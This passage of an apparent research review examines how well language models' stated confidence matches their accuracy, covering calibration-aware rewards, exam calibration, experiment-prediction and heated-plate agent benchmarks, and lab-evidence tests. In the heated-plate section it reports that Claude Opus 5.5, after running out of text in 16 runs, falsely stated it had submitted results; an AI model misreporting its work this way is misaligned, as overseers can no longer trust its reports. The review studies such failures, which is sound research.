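Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model might avoid guessing on a test that announces one but still guess in ordinary use. Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out the size of an error and any partial expression of doubt. In scientific work, a conductivity that is 12% too low and one that is 70% too high are both wrong but have very different consequences, and an interval score can distinguish them.

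Kalai and colleagues also reject calibration error as a measure of hallucination, although Humanity's Last Exam reports it and its developers link it loosely to hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the largest possible error but never hallucinates. This logic is sound, and it is a good reason to report accuracy and abstentions alongside calibration. Calibration is still worth reporting, because a researcher can safely ignore a wrong answer marked 0% but not one marked 95%. Kalai and colleagues reply that many users disregard such warnings and that it may be better to withhold the answer.

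OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain. It therefore rejects some critics' view that hallucination is inevitable, though the result about pretraining might seem to support that view.

The proof and the remedy don't contradict each other, because they use "calibrated" in different senses. In the proof, it means that the model's probabilities match how often certain kinds of text occur. A model calibrated in this sense must produce some false birthdays, since it outputs "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in the training text. In the remedy, it means that the confidence the model states in its answers is accurate. This is still possible after the model is trained to abstain on every unfamiliar birthday, even though that training breaks the match with the text.

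Hu and colleagues argue that better models will not solve the problem without a change in grading. They cite a study of models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in which the larger ones were no better calibrated. But that study was about the probabilities of generated text, and newer models sometimes state better ranges, as the Claude models did for the heated plate.

Users may also prefer one direct answer to a list of hedged possibilities. Hu and colleagues respond that software needs a reliable confidence figure even if no user sees it, for instance to decide when to call a tool or pass a result to a person. This argument is persuasive for laboratories, where acting on a wrong result is expensive.

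### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. The classic evidence that it harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated, but they were much less so after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues surveyed later reports on major models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the before-and-after comparison for the models they use.

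Training can work against calibration when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because a lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer and the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such a reward will produce overconfidence because it measures only accuracy, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes it as an incentive to guess.

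Damani and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then measured its stated confidence on similar questions and on six other tests, including GPQA and school mathematics.

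| Training | Similar questions: right | AUROC | ECE | Other tests: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model scored as if it had stated 100% confidence every time, which would give an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers (37% on the similar questions and 46% on the other tests).

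The model's stated confidence was already a poor guide to its accuracy before reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's scores imply that its stated confidence averaged about 93%. On questions similar to those used in training, ordinary reinforcement learning even reduced the calibration error, because accuracy rose while confidence had little room to rise. It did modest harm to calibration on the other tests and to the ranking of answers by confidence.

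This qualifies the popular account that pretraining produces a calibrated model and post-training ruins its calibration. The account fits GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. In Damani's experiment, the model's stated percentages were poor from the start, and the right-or-wrong reward provided no incentive to improve them.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The last row of the table shows the effect of a different reward. For an answer with stated confidence q, Damani and colleagues used

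reward = v − (q − v)²,

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

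which is smallest when q equals p. For the model that got 40 of 100 answers right, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.49, while stating 40% gives 0.24.

With honest confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence avoids the penalty but earns no reward.

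Some proper scoring rules lack this property. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With this penalty in place of the Brier score, an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. A wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

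Damani's reward is also directly connected to the threshold penalty, which *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over all thresholds. Giving a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t keeps the scores finite without changing the best strategy. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Averaged over all t from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2, exactly half of what Damani's reward gives in each case. A test that penalizes guessing at every threshold therefore encourages the same behaviour as a training method that rewards honest percentages.

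Other researchers have varied the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier penalty to the probabilities a model gives to the possible confidence figures, and proves that the penalty is lowest when the model always states the figure closest to its true success rate. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Narrow Decision Models* skips reinforcement learning when the right answer is known, because training directly on the scoring rule leads to the same optimum with less noise. It recommends reinforcement learning when only the outcome of the chosen action is observable. This is often true of experiments, since a laboratory learns only the results of those it runs.

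In Damani's experiment, the reward barely reduced accuracy and cut the calibration error on similar questions to 0.03. On the other tests the error was still 0.21, about half that of the untrained model but far too large for a scientist to rely on the stated percentages. A variant trained first on 500 written analyses of uncertainty and then on mathematics had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unrelated tests dropped significantly. These results come from one small model, and they don't show how well the method would work on a frontier model or whether any company already uses something like it.

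Training of this kind also needs a known correct answer to every question, which is much easier to get in trivia and school mathematics than in biology. A model will therefore probably learn calibrated confidence mostly from questions unlike those a biologist asks, and the experiment found a smaller improvement on questions unlike the training ones.

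## How well stated confidence matches the truth in scientific tasks

Exams provide the longest record of how well frontier models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, because every question has a known answer and a model can give a percentage confidence in its reply within seconds. Scientists more often need to know how far to trust a predicted result or a measured value. Models have done very differently on these tasks, partly because an agent that measures something can collect more evidence before answering, and partly because some tests used older models than others.

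### An exam made of questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. Models give a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. When the exam came out, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had an RMS calibration error of 89%. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most accurate model in the comparison, with 13.4% right and a calibration error of 80%.

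Scale AI's figures of 1 May 2026, reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*, give the latest calibration errors on the exam and cover much newer models. The last column of the table gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Date | Right | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
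| o3-mini | 2025 | 13.4% | 80% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's but still close to that of a model that never expresses doubt, so nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing more answers. GPT-5.4 Pro and Opus 4.7 are about 17 points below the last column, so they must have expressed real doubt on some questions. Progress has also been uneven, since the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page already included a model with an error of 34% in August 2025. That is lower than any error in the table, although the model got only 20.3% of the questions right.

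The way the organisers chose the questions makes models look more overconfident than they are. They tried each submission on several frontier models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 submissions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, which is perfect calibration. If the organisers keep only the 200 it got wrong, its confidence on those questions is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 80%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design, and the same must be true of the high calibration error. Models released later weren't used to select the questions, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the exam probably still has too many questions on which newer models are confidently wrong.

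*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a July test of 15 models, found milder calibration problems on questions that models can mostly answer. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would get a Brier penalty of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-calibrated model, scored 0.103, and a human tester scored 0.105. Because there was only one tester, this near tie is weak evidence of how Opus compares with people in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, but was not the best calibrated. Five models scored worse than the guesser.

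### Questions with the wrong answer

Some confident answers marked wrong on Humanity's Last Exam were correct. One question was about a method for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. Test takers had to give the acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between hardware routines, but by the definition of the method, the rate is exactly 1. A model that answered "1" with 95% confidence therefore lost a point for accuracy and also looked overconfident.

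In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several frontier models attempted the question eight times to see whether the answer could be reproduced, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143, mostly after two teams had independently proposed repairs. The other 689 remained uncertain, usually because checking them required rare expertise or an assumption that the question left out.

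The table shows how the corrections affected three models' scores on the text-only questions. "Revised questions" are those where the question or the answer changed, not just the explanation.

| Model | All questions: right | All questions: calibration error | Revised questions: right | Revised questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56% → 49% | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% |
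| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45% → 36% | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40% → 32% | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% |

In every row, the calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, probably because the models' confidence stayed about the same while the corrections turned many confident wrong answers into confident right ones. Overall, faulty questions and answer keys account for about an eighth of Gemini 3 Pro's original calibration error and a fifth of the error for the other two models, so most of the overconfidence is real. Even after the corrections, Gemini's calibration error of 49% is close to the 52% it would have had by claiming certainty every time.

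These fractions could be too low, because some of the 689 uncertain questions may also have wrong keys. They could also be too high, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when checking the keys, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers that models tend to give. Clearer questions are also easier to answer. The exam's organisers now maintain their own cleaned-up version, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes it as a replacement for when frontier models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which faulty questions prevent higher scores.

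Later accuracy figures are weak evidence about calibration. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% accuracy. A model with that accuracy could state 100% confidence in every answer and still have a calibration error of only 44.5%, lower than Opus 4.7's. As accuracy rises, calibration error on this exam will fall whether or not models get better at recognising what they don't know.

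### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence on a task closer to a scientist's work, predicting the result of an experiment. It uses 405 results from physics, chemistry and biology papers that first appeared after March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. One task describes a compact source of cold rubidium atoms, including the angle and tuning of its laser beams, and the model has to predict what the researchers found. Some tasks offer three or four options, while others require a written prediction or a number that falls within a range set by experts.

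In April 2026 the 15 models, without web access, got between 14% and 26% of the predictions right. Human experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, got about 20% right in their own fields. The predictions were hard even for the experts, who got only 9% right in chemistry.

Models and experts also rated each question from 1 to 5 on three scales: their confidence in the answer, the difficulty of the question, and its feasibility, meaning whether one could predict the outcome without an experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, and it also rose with their confidence. The models got roughly 20% right whatever rating they gave, and often rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

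This difference matters more in practice than the similar averages. Since the experts averaged about 20%, at most about a fifth of their predictions can have had the top feasibility rating. But a laboratory could act on those predictions with some confidence and spend its budget on the experiments whose outcomes nobody could foresee. It couldn't use the models' ratings this way, because even their most confident predictions would be wrong about four times out of five.

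SciPredict uses confidence ratings from 1 to 5, which aren't probabilities, so it can measure how well the ratings rank the answers but not calibration in the strict sense. Still, a model can hardly be called calibrated if it is right only 20% of the time when it reports "very high confidence".

Sehwag and colleagues found that the models did better on questions whose outcomes experts had rated as more feasible to predict, but the models' confidence did not reflect this difference. A scientist deciding whether to use a model's prediction can therefore learn more from their own judgment of whether the outcome is predictable than from the model's confidence.

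Giving the models relevant background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average but left their stated confidence roughly the same. When the models wrote their own background notes instead, their accuracy usually fell.

SciPredict tested models from 2025, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether the newest models still lack the experts' ability to tell when an outcome is predictable.

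### The heated plate in full

Weston and colleagues gave agents a heated plate and let them collect more data, whereas a model that predicts an experiment must answer before seeing any. Each agent could choose the heater's power, how long to heat and where to put the thermometers. It had to report the plate's conductivity, its heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and the rate at which its back loses heat to the air, with a 95% range for each. Nine models attempted each of 93 tasks three times in October and November 2026, for a total of 2,511 runs.

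In about 30% of the tasks, nothing was wrong, so an agent that distrusted every simulator would gain nothing. The other tasks each had a hidden flaw:

- The first experiment was too uninformative to separate the three properties.
- The simulator divided the plate or the time into steps that were too coarse, which the agent could correct.
- The agent had several simulators to choose from, and had to find the right one.
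- The simulator lacked real physics, and the agent had no correct alternative.

The missing physics was a glued joint, conductivity that changes with temperature, heat radiating from the front, or heat escaping through the sides. Some of these 38 tasks also had a simulator that was too coarse. Before testing any model, Weston and colleagues ran simple scripted strategies to check that the tasks rewarded good judgment. A script given the truth beat a sensible routine, which beat one that naively fitted everything.

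The table gives coverage at default settings.

| Model | Uninformative data | Simulator too coarse | Right simulator on offer | Physics missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 49% |
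| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 37% | 96% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88% | 83% | 97% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 37% | 85% | 22% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 86% | 77% | 94% | 20% |

The three Claude 5.5 models did almost perfectly when the right physics was available to them, but their coverage fell sharply when it wasn't. The contrast was clearest for Opus, which chose well whenever the list of simulators included the right one but had only 30% coverage when every simulator on the list was wrong, although only three tasks tested this. A general tendency to state narrow ranges can't explain these results, because it would have hurt Opus in the other conditions too.

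### Why asking for wider ranges failed

Weston and colleagues advised widening the ranges, explaining that the ranges from the fitting software assume a correct simulator, but this changed the Claude 5.5 models' coverage by one percentage point or less.

The main problem was the error in Opus's estimates, more than the width of its ranges. Its estimates were typically 17% away from the truth, and its ranges typically reached about 8% either side of the estimate. Astra's ranges were narrower, at about 3% either side, but its estimates were typically within about 0.2% of the truth. To widen a range by the right amount, an agent needs a rough estimate of how wrong the simulator is. The fitting software can't provide this estimate, because it assumes that thermometer noise is the only source of error when it calculates uncertainty.

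Identifying the missing effect helped agents give ranges that contained the truth, but did not guarantee it. Two language models judged whether each agent's conclusions named the effect, with the agent's identity hidden. Fable named it in 89% of runs, Astra in 66%, Opus in 35% and Haiku in 14%. When Opus named it, 23% of its ranges still missed the truth. Astra's ranges contained the truth every time it named the effect, and 82% of the time when it didn't. A grader who gave credit for a correct explanation would therefore have overrated Opus and underrated Astra.

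Astra did better mainly because of the experiments it ran. In 70% of the runs with missing physics, it heated the plate gently, which almost eliminated effects that grow with temperature. Opus did this in 8% of those runs. Astra also ran short experiments that ended before much heat could escape through the sides. When it suspected a joint, it placed thermometers inside the plate and measured the conductivity on either side. It then based its answer on one experiment that the simulator could reproduce almost to within the noise. Opus typically pooled several experiments and was left with a misfit of about 21 times the noise. It also used only about half of its four extra experiments, while Astra used them all.

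Running a gentle experiment isn't enough if the agent ignores the result. Sonnet 5.5 ran a gentle experiment in 48 runs, but in 37 of them it based its final answer on data that the simulator did not fit. Its coverage across all 48 runs was 49%.

The Claude 5.5 models received a paragraph describing Astra's strategy, with instructions to find conditions where the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and base the estimate on those data. Coverage rose slightly overall, but the change varied widely between the four kinds of missing physics, as the results for Opus show.

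| Missing physics | Coverage without the advice | Coverage with it | Typical error without the advice | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity changes with temperature | 73% | 98% | 6% | 1% |
| Radiation from the front | 70% | 63% | 11% | 4% |
| Glued joint | 77% | 80% | 35% | 24% |
| Heat loss through the sides | 35% | 32% | 21% | 21% |

The advice helped most when the models could follow it by changing one setting. Gentle heating, for example, almost completely solves the first problem. Radiation also weakens at lower temperatures, but the experiment should be short too, and the models rarely did both. Their errors shrank, but so did their stated ranges, so the true value still often fell outside them. Gentle heating doesn't remove a joint in the plate, and to find the joint, the models must reason about where the temperature drops. To account for heat loss through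 the sides, they must consider time.

Weston and colleagues had written this advice after looking at Astra's work on the same tasks, so the advice could have fit those tasks too well. They generated new tasks, fixed the analysis plan in advance and tested the advice again. Interval scores improved by factors of 1.7 to 2.2, and coverage rose by at most four percentage points, so the original result was not specific to the first set of tasks.

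### What more reasoning changed

Extra reasoning helped the Claude 5.5 models where advice did not. The table compares, on the tasks with missing physics, each model's default reasoning setting with the highest setting Weston and colleagues tried. Token counts are the median each model wrote per task.

| Model | Default coverage | Default tokens | Highest-setting coverage | Highest-setting tokens |
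|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 3,300 | 100% | 19,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 20,800 | 98% | 98,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 3,500 | 93% | 75,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 2,700 | 89% | 86,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 7,400 | 90% | 95,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 8,200 | 45% | 12,200 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 800 | 21% | 8,200 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 15,900 | 17% | 20,000 |

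The Claude 5.5 models' interval scores also improved on the tasks where nothing was wrong. Widening every range would have made those scores worse, so hedging alone doesn't explain the improvement. At maximum effort, Opus named the missing effect in 93% of runs and based its answer on a single experiment in 99%, but it heated the plate gently in only 18%. It mostly got better at choosing which of its data to trust and how far, whereas Astra had designed experiments that the simulator could explain. Opus's data were still worse than Astra's, with a misfit of about five times the noise, and Astra kept a clear lead when both models ran at maximum effort.

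Maximum effort also produced a new kind of false confidence. Opus reached the text limit in 33 runs and so gave no answer, but in 16 of them it ended by saying it had submitted its results.

The older Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight models gained almost nothing. One likely reason is that they seldom recognised the missing physics, however long they reasoned. At their highest settings, Sonnet 4.5 named it in 11% of runs, Gemma in 3% and Muse in none, compared with 63% to 93% for the Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet 4.5 and Muse wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much at the higher setting, so they might still benefit from reasoning for much longer. Gemma wrote ten times as much, so a small increase in reasoning doesn't explain its result.

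Lowering the effort setting can also reduce coverage. Fable 5.2's coverage fell from 99% at its default to 85% at medium effort and 80% at low, where it wrote slightly less than Astra does by default. The cost of good coverage also varies widely. Haiku 5.5 reached 90% at maximum effort for $0.09 per task, while Astra cost $1.04 and Fable $1.56 at their default settings.

### How far one simulated plate can support a general claim

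The heated-plate results are strong evidence that the two best models, Fable and Astra, are rarely overconfident on this problem at default settings. The true values are exact, no language model scores the ranges, and the gap between these two models and the rest at default settings is far too large to be due to chance. The results don't show that the two models are calibrated.

Even here, the models' ranges don't match the 95% target very closely. The 38 tasks with missing physics produced 342 ranges per model. Well-calibrated ranges would miss the truth in about 17 of them, but Fable's missed in about three. Its ranges were wider than necessary, which is much safer than being too narrow. Astra's average of 94% is close to the target, but it combines 99% or more for joints and temperature-dependent conductivity with 85% for heat loss through the sides. If Astra's errors followed a bell curve,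 a 95% range would extend about three times as far as its typical error, but its ranges extended more than ten times as far. Astra was too cautious on most tasks and slightly overconfident on those involving heat loss through the sides.

A larger problem is that the strategy depends on the plate. Gentle heating works because the flawed simulator is nearly right under some conditions, and an agent can find them with four experiments that take few resources. All four missing effects are also textbook pitfalls of this measurement. A biologist studying a cell culture may have no equivalent of gentle heating and no simulator that is right under any conditions. Real thermometers can also develop faults that the simulation leaves out.

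Weston and colleagues argue that recognising a wrong model and using measurements to work around it is a general skill, and they plan to add other domains. This is plausible, but so far nobody has tested it with their method. They also collected no human results, so it's unclear whether a trained experimenter with the same budget would do better than Astra or make the same mistakes as Opus.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that calibration doesn't transfer easily. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. But when *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested agents on questions they had to answer from buried evidence,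 six models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 167 wrong answers in total, 120 of them with a stated confidence of about 80% or more. Confident errors can occur even with good calibration if right answers are common enough, but these models routinely claimed 90% to 100% confidence and were right far less often.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) tested how well ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model substantially overestimated its chances, but its estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. A mathematician could use them to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to predict whether it would succeed.

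Astra and Fable 5.2 are newer than the models in these studies and may well do better. A laboratory could check this fairly easily for any property with trusted reference samples by giving the agent samples with their certified values withheld and counting how many of its 95% ranges contain those values. As with the plate, the test should include cases where the agent's usual model of the sample is wrong, because Opus looked perfectly calibrated until it was given such cases.

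## Reading laboratory evidence and choosing the next experiment

The agents with the heated plate received clean columns of temperatures, and software carried out every experiment exactly as they requested it. A wet lab is less convenient. A biologist who wants bacteria to carry a new gene has to interpret a smudged photograph, decide which colony to grow, write down volumes and times, pipette the liquids, and notice if the incubator cooled overnight. Hands-on execution is therefore a chain of five abilities:

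- reading raw evidence, such as an image or an instrument's output
- choosing the next step
- turning that choice into exact instructions
- handling the sample
- noticing that something has gone wrong

A mistake in any one of these five abilities can spoil the experiment. Researchers can test the first two with files from past experiments, but testing the other three usually requires real instruments or a person at the bench.

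An agent can fail at reading laboratory evidence or choosing the next experiment for three reasons. It may misperceive the evidence. It may lack the knowledge to interpret the evidence or to think of a suitable test. Or it may have poor judgment and choose badly even when it reads the evidence correctly and knows the science.

### Reading gels and plates

OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026, arguing that tests built around published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Ligo, an enzyme design company, drew the benchmark's 100 tasks from real experiments. An agent receives photographs of gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images or instrument readings. It has to interpret them, find errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

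At a very high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. The 23-point gain between the two OpenAI models suggests that this weakness is shrinking quickly. But OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't mean the model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory, and sees room for improvement in interpreting images, checking controls and using the context of an experiment.

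One of Astra's errors came in a task on colony PCR, a quick way to find out which bacterial colonies have taken up a piece of DNA. The biologist copies a stretch of DNA from each colony and puts the copies in a gel, where an electric field pulls short fragments further than long ones, leaving a pattern of bands for each colony. Astra correctly distinguished two patterns but failed to connect them with the design of the experiment. It matched them to the wrong samples and so picked the wrong colony. A laboratory that followed its advice could have spent days growing the wrong bacteria.

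Another error was more clearly one of perception. When Astra counted the colonies on a plate, it missed some and marked empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. That may be accurate enough for estimating how many bacteria were in a sample, since chance alone makes a count of around 100 colonies vary by about 10% from plate to plate. But the error in the total is smaller than the number of mistakes, because missed colonies and false ones partly cancel. For example, an agent that missed 10 of 100 colonies and marked 22 empty spots would also get a total 12% too high, and if a robot then picked colonies at the marked positions, about one pick in five would contain no colony.

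### Tasks with figures and files

A larger test from June 2026, *LifeSciBench*, also points to trouble with raw evidence. For this test, 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote 750 tasks, ranging from interpreting data to planning experiments and assessing a drug's risks. Liu, Ho and colleagues gave the tasks to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized model for the life sciences. Each model could search the web but had to answer without asking questions or receiving feedback. An answer passed if it earned at least 70% of the points in the task's rubric. There were 171 tasks that no model passed.

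OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) compares the pass rates of its two leading models on text-only tasks and on tasks with figures, data files or links.

| Model | All tasks | Text only | With figures, files or links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.7% | 29.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-Rosalind | 36.1% | 45.1% | 28.1% |

GPT-Rosalind outscored GPT-5.5 by 15 percentage points on text-only tasks but by only 6 on tasks with attached files. Specialization in biology therefore seems to have helped most where the model had no raw evidence to interpret. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and those with files may be harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate perception. A cleaner test would ask each question twice, once with a figure and once with an expert's description of it. Still, OpenAI's closer analysis found that the models had trouble extracting information from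 complex figures and large sequence files and using it in their answers.

In one published task, an early misreading can make a model fail the whole task. The model receives measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour and has to sort the measured spots into four clusters, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted treatments. Identifying the clusters is worth 30 of the rubric's 76 points, so a model that misread them all could earn at most 46 points, or 61%, and would fail even if it recommended the right drugs.

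GPT-Rosalind had particular difficulty with precise answers, passing 14.8% of the tasks that required a number and 24.0% of those that required a sequence or molecular structure. OpenAI acknowledges that a strict rubric leaves less room for small errors in such answers. Strict grading is reasonable for many of these answers, because a biologist who orders a strand of DNA needs every letter to be right.

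AI agents can do well with biological data when they can analyse it by computer. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) tests agents on complete investigations of this kind. On 5 November 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3%. These models are newer than those in LifeSciBench, and an agent can analyse a data file by writing code and correcting it over many steps. That approach helps less with interpreting a blurred band. GPT-Rosalind's score dates from June, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) introduced a successor on 30 October, so the best current model may do considerably better.

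### Choosing which experiment comes first

LabBench, from September 2026, tests whether agents can choose a sensible next step from laboratory evidence, using 20 decisions that real laboratories faced in drug discovery and genomics. Reilly and colleagues gave five agents one attempt at each decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, followed by Grok 4.7 with 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 with 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 18.4%. Opus scored no higher than Astra despite taking a median of about 35 minutes per task, compared with Astra's 5.

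The agents did much better at describing evidence than at acting on it. They met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, such as what a measurement represents, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. Opus did best on the 70 criteria for experiment design, meeting 9% of them, while Astra met 3%. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

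Reilly and colleagues conclude that agents are excellent at interpreting earlier experiments. That is generous, since the agents met only 47% of the interpretation criteria, the easiest type. They met 21% of the criteria for ranking next experiments. The gap between the two scores is better evidence than either score alone that agents are worse at choosing experiments than at interpreting them. But the ranking criteria may also be stricter, because several descriptions of a measurement can be acceptable while only one experiment can be ranked first.

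Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for AI developers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that current models fail these tasks and that suitable data could fix the problem. It also reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, which lowers the scores.

All five agents missed the same 182 of the 406 criteria. If their failures had been unrelated and every criterion equally hard, they would have had only about 60 misses in common. Shared blind spots may partly explain this, but some criteria may also have been unreasonable because no agent could have inferred from the records what the laboratory wanted.

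### What one sentence can change

Reilly and colleagues tested whether the tasks were fair by using five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. They added one sentence to each task that pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. Astra then made the same choice as the laboratory in all five.

One task concerned four compounds that kill cells. Within 15 minutes, one of them strongly activated NF-κB, a group of proteins that switch on inflammatory genes. Nobody had tested whether this activation killed the cells or merely accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed a suitable test but ranked it second. After the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." was added to the task, Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 of the 20 criteria.

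Most of the agents had already thought of the right experiment but gave it the wrong priority, so lack of knowledge can't explain that failure. The jump of 11 criteria shows that many criteria in a task can depend on a single decision, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the agent made 16 separate mistakes.

In another task, the agents had to choose the amount of enzyme and the treatment time for cutting DNA into pieces for sequencing. A graph for each option showed the sizes of the resulting pieces. All five agents chose the option with the larger typical size, 238 DNA letters instead of 210, despite a broad shoulder in its graph that extended past 1,000 letters. The shoulder came from DNA that the enzyme had not cut properly. After receiving a one-sentence instruction to judge the whole distribution, Astra chose the cleaner option, as the laboratory had. It could evidently read the shoulder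 but had not considered it important. Correcting this main decision raised the score on the task only from 35% to 40%.

These experiments are good evidence that Astra had the necessary knowledge in those five cases, but weaker evidence about how to help it. Whoever wrote the hints knew the answers. If an agent has designed only one experiment that can separate cause from bystander, telling it to run that kind of experiment first nearly gives it the answer. A scientist who doesn't yet know what the agent has overlooked can't write that hint. General advice may be less effective, as it was for most of the flaws in the heated-plate simulator. Astra also attempted each hinted task only once, and some of its decisions might have changed on a second attempt without any hint.

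### When the agent can run its own experiments

LabBench ends with a recommendation, so the agent never receives the result of its experiment. *TwinLab-Bench* lets agents run experiments and revise their ideas in 52 tasks drawn from the records of real laboratories. The agent gets only the notebooks, data and provisional conclusions from before a cutoff date, then describes an experiment in ordinary language. A second AI agent simulates the laboratory. It looks up the recorded result or calculates one from the laboratory's data, and counts the experiment against a fixed budget. At the end, a language-model judge compares the agent's report with what the real laboratory later found.

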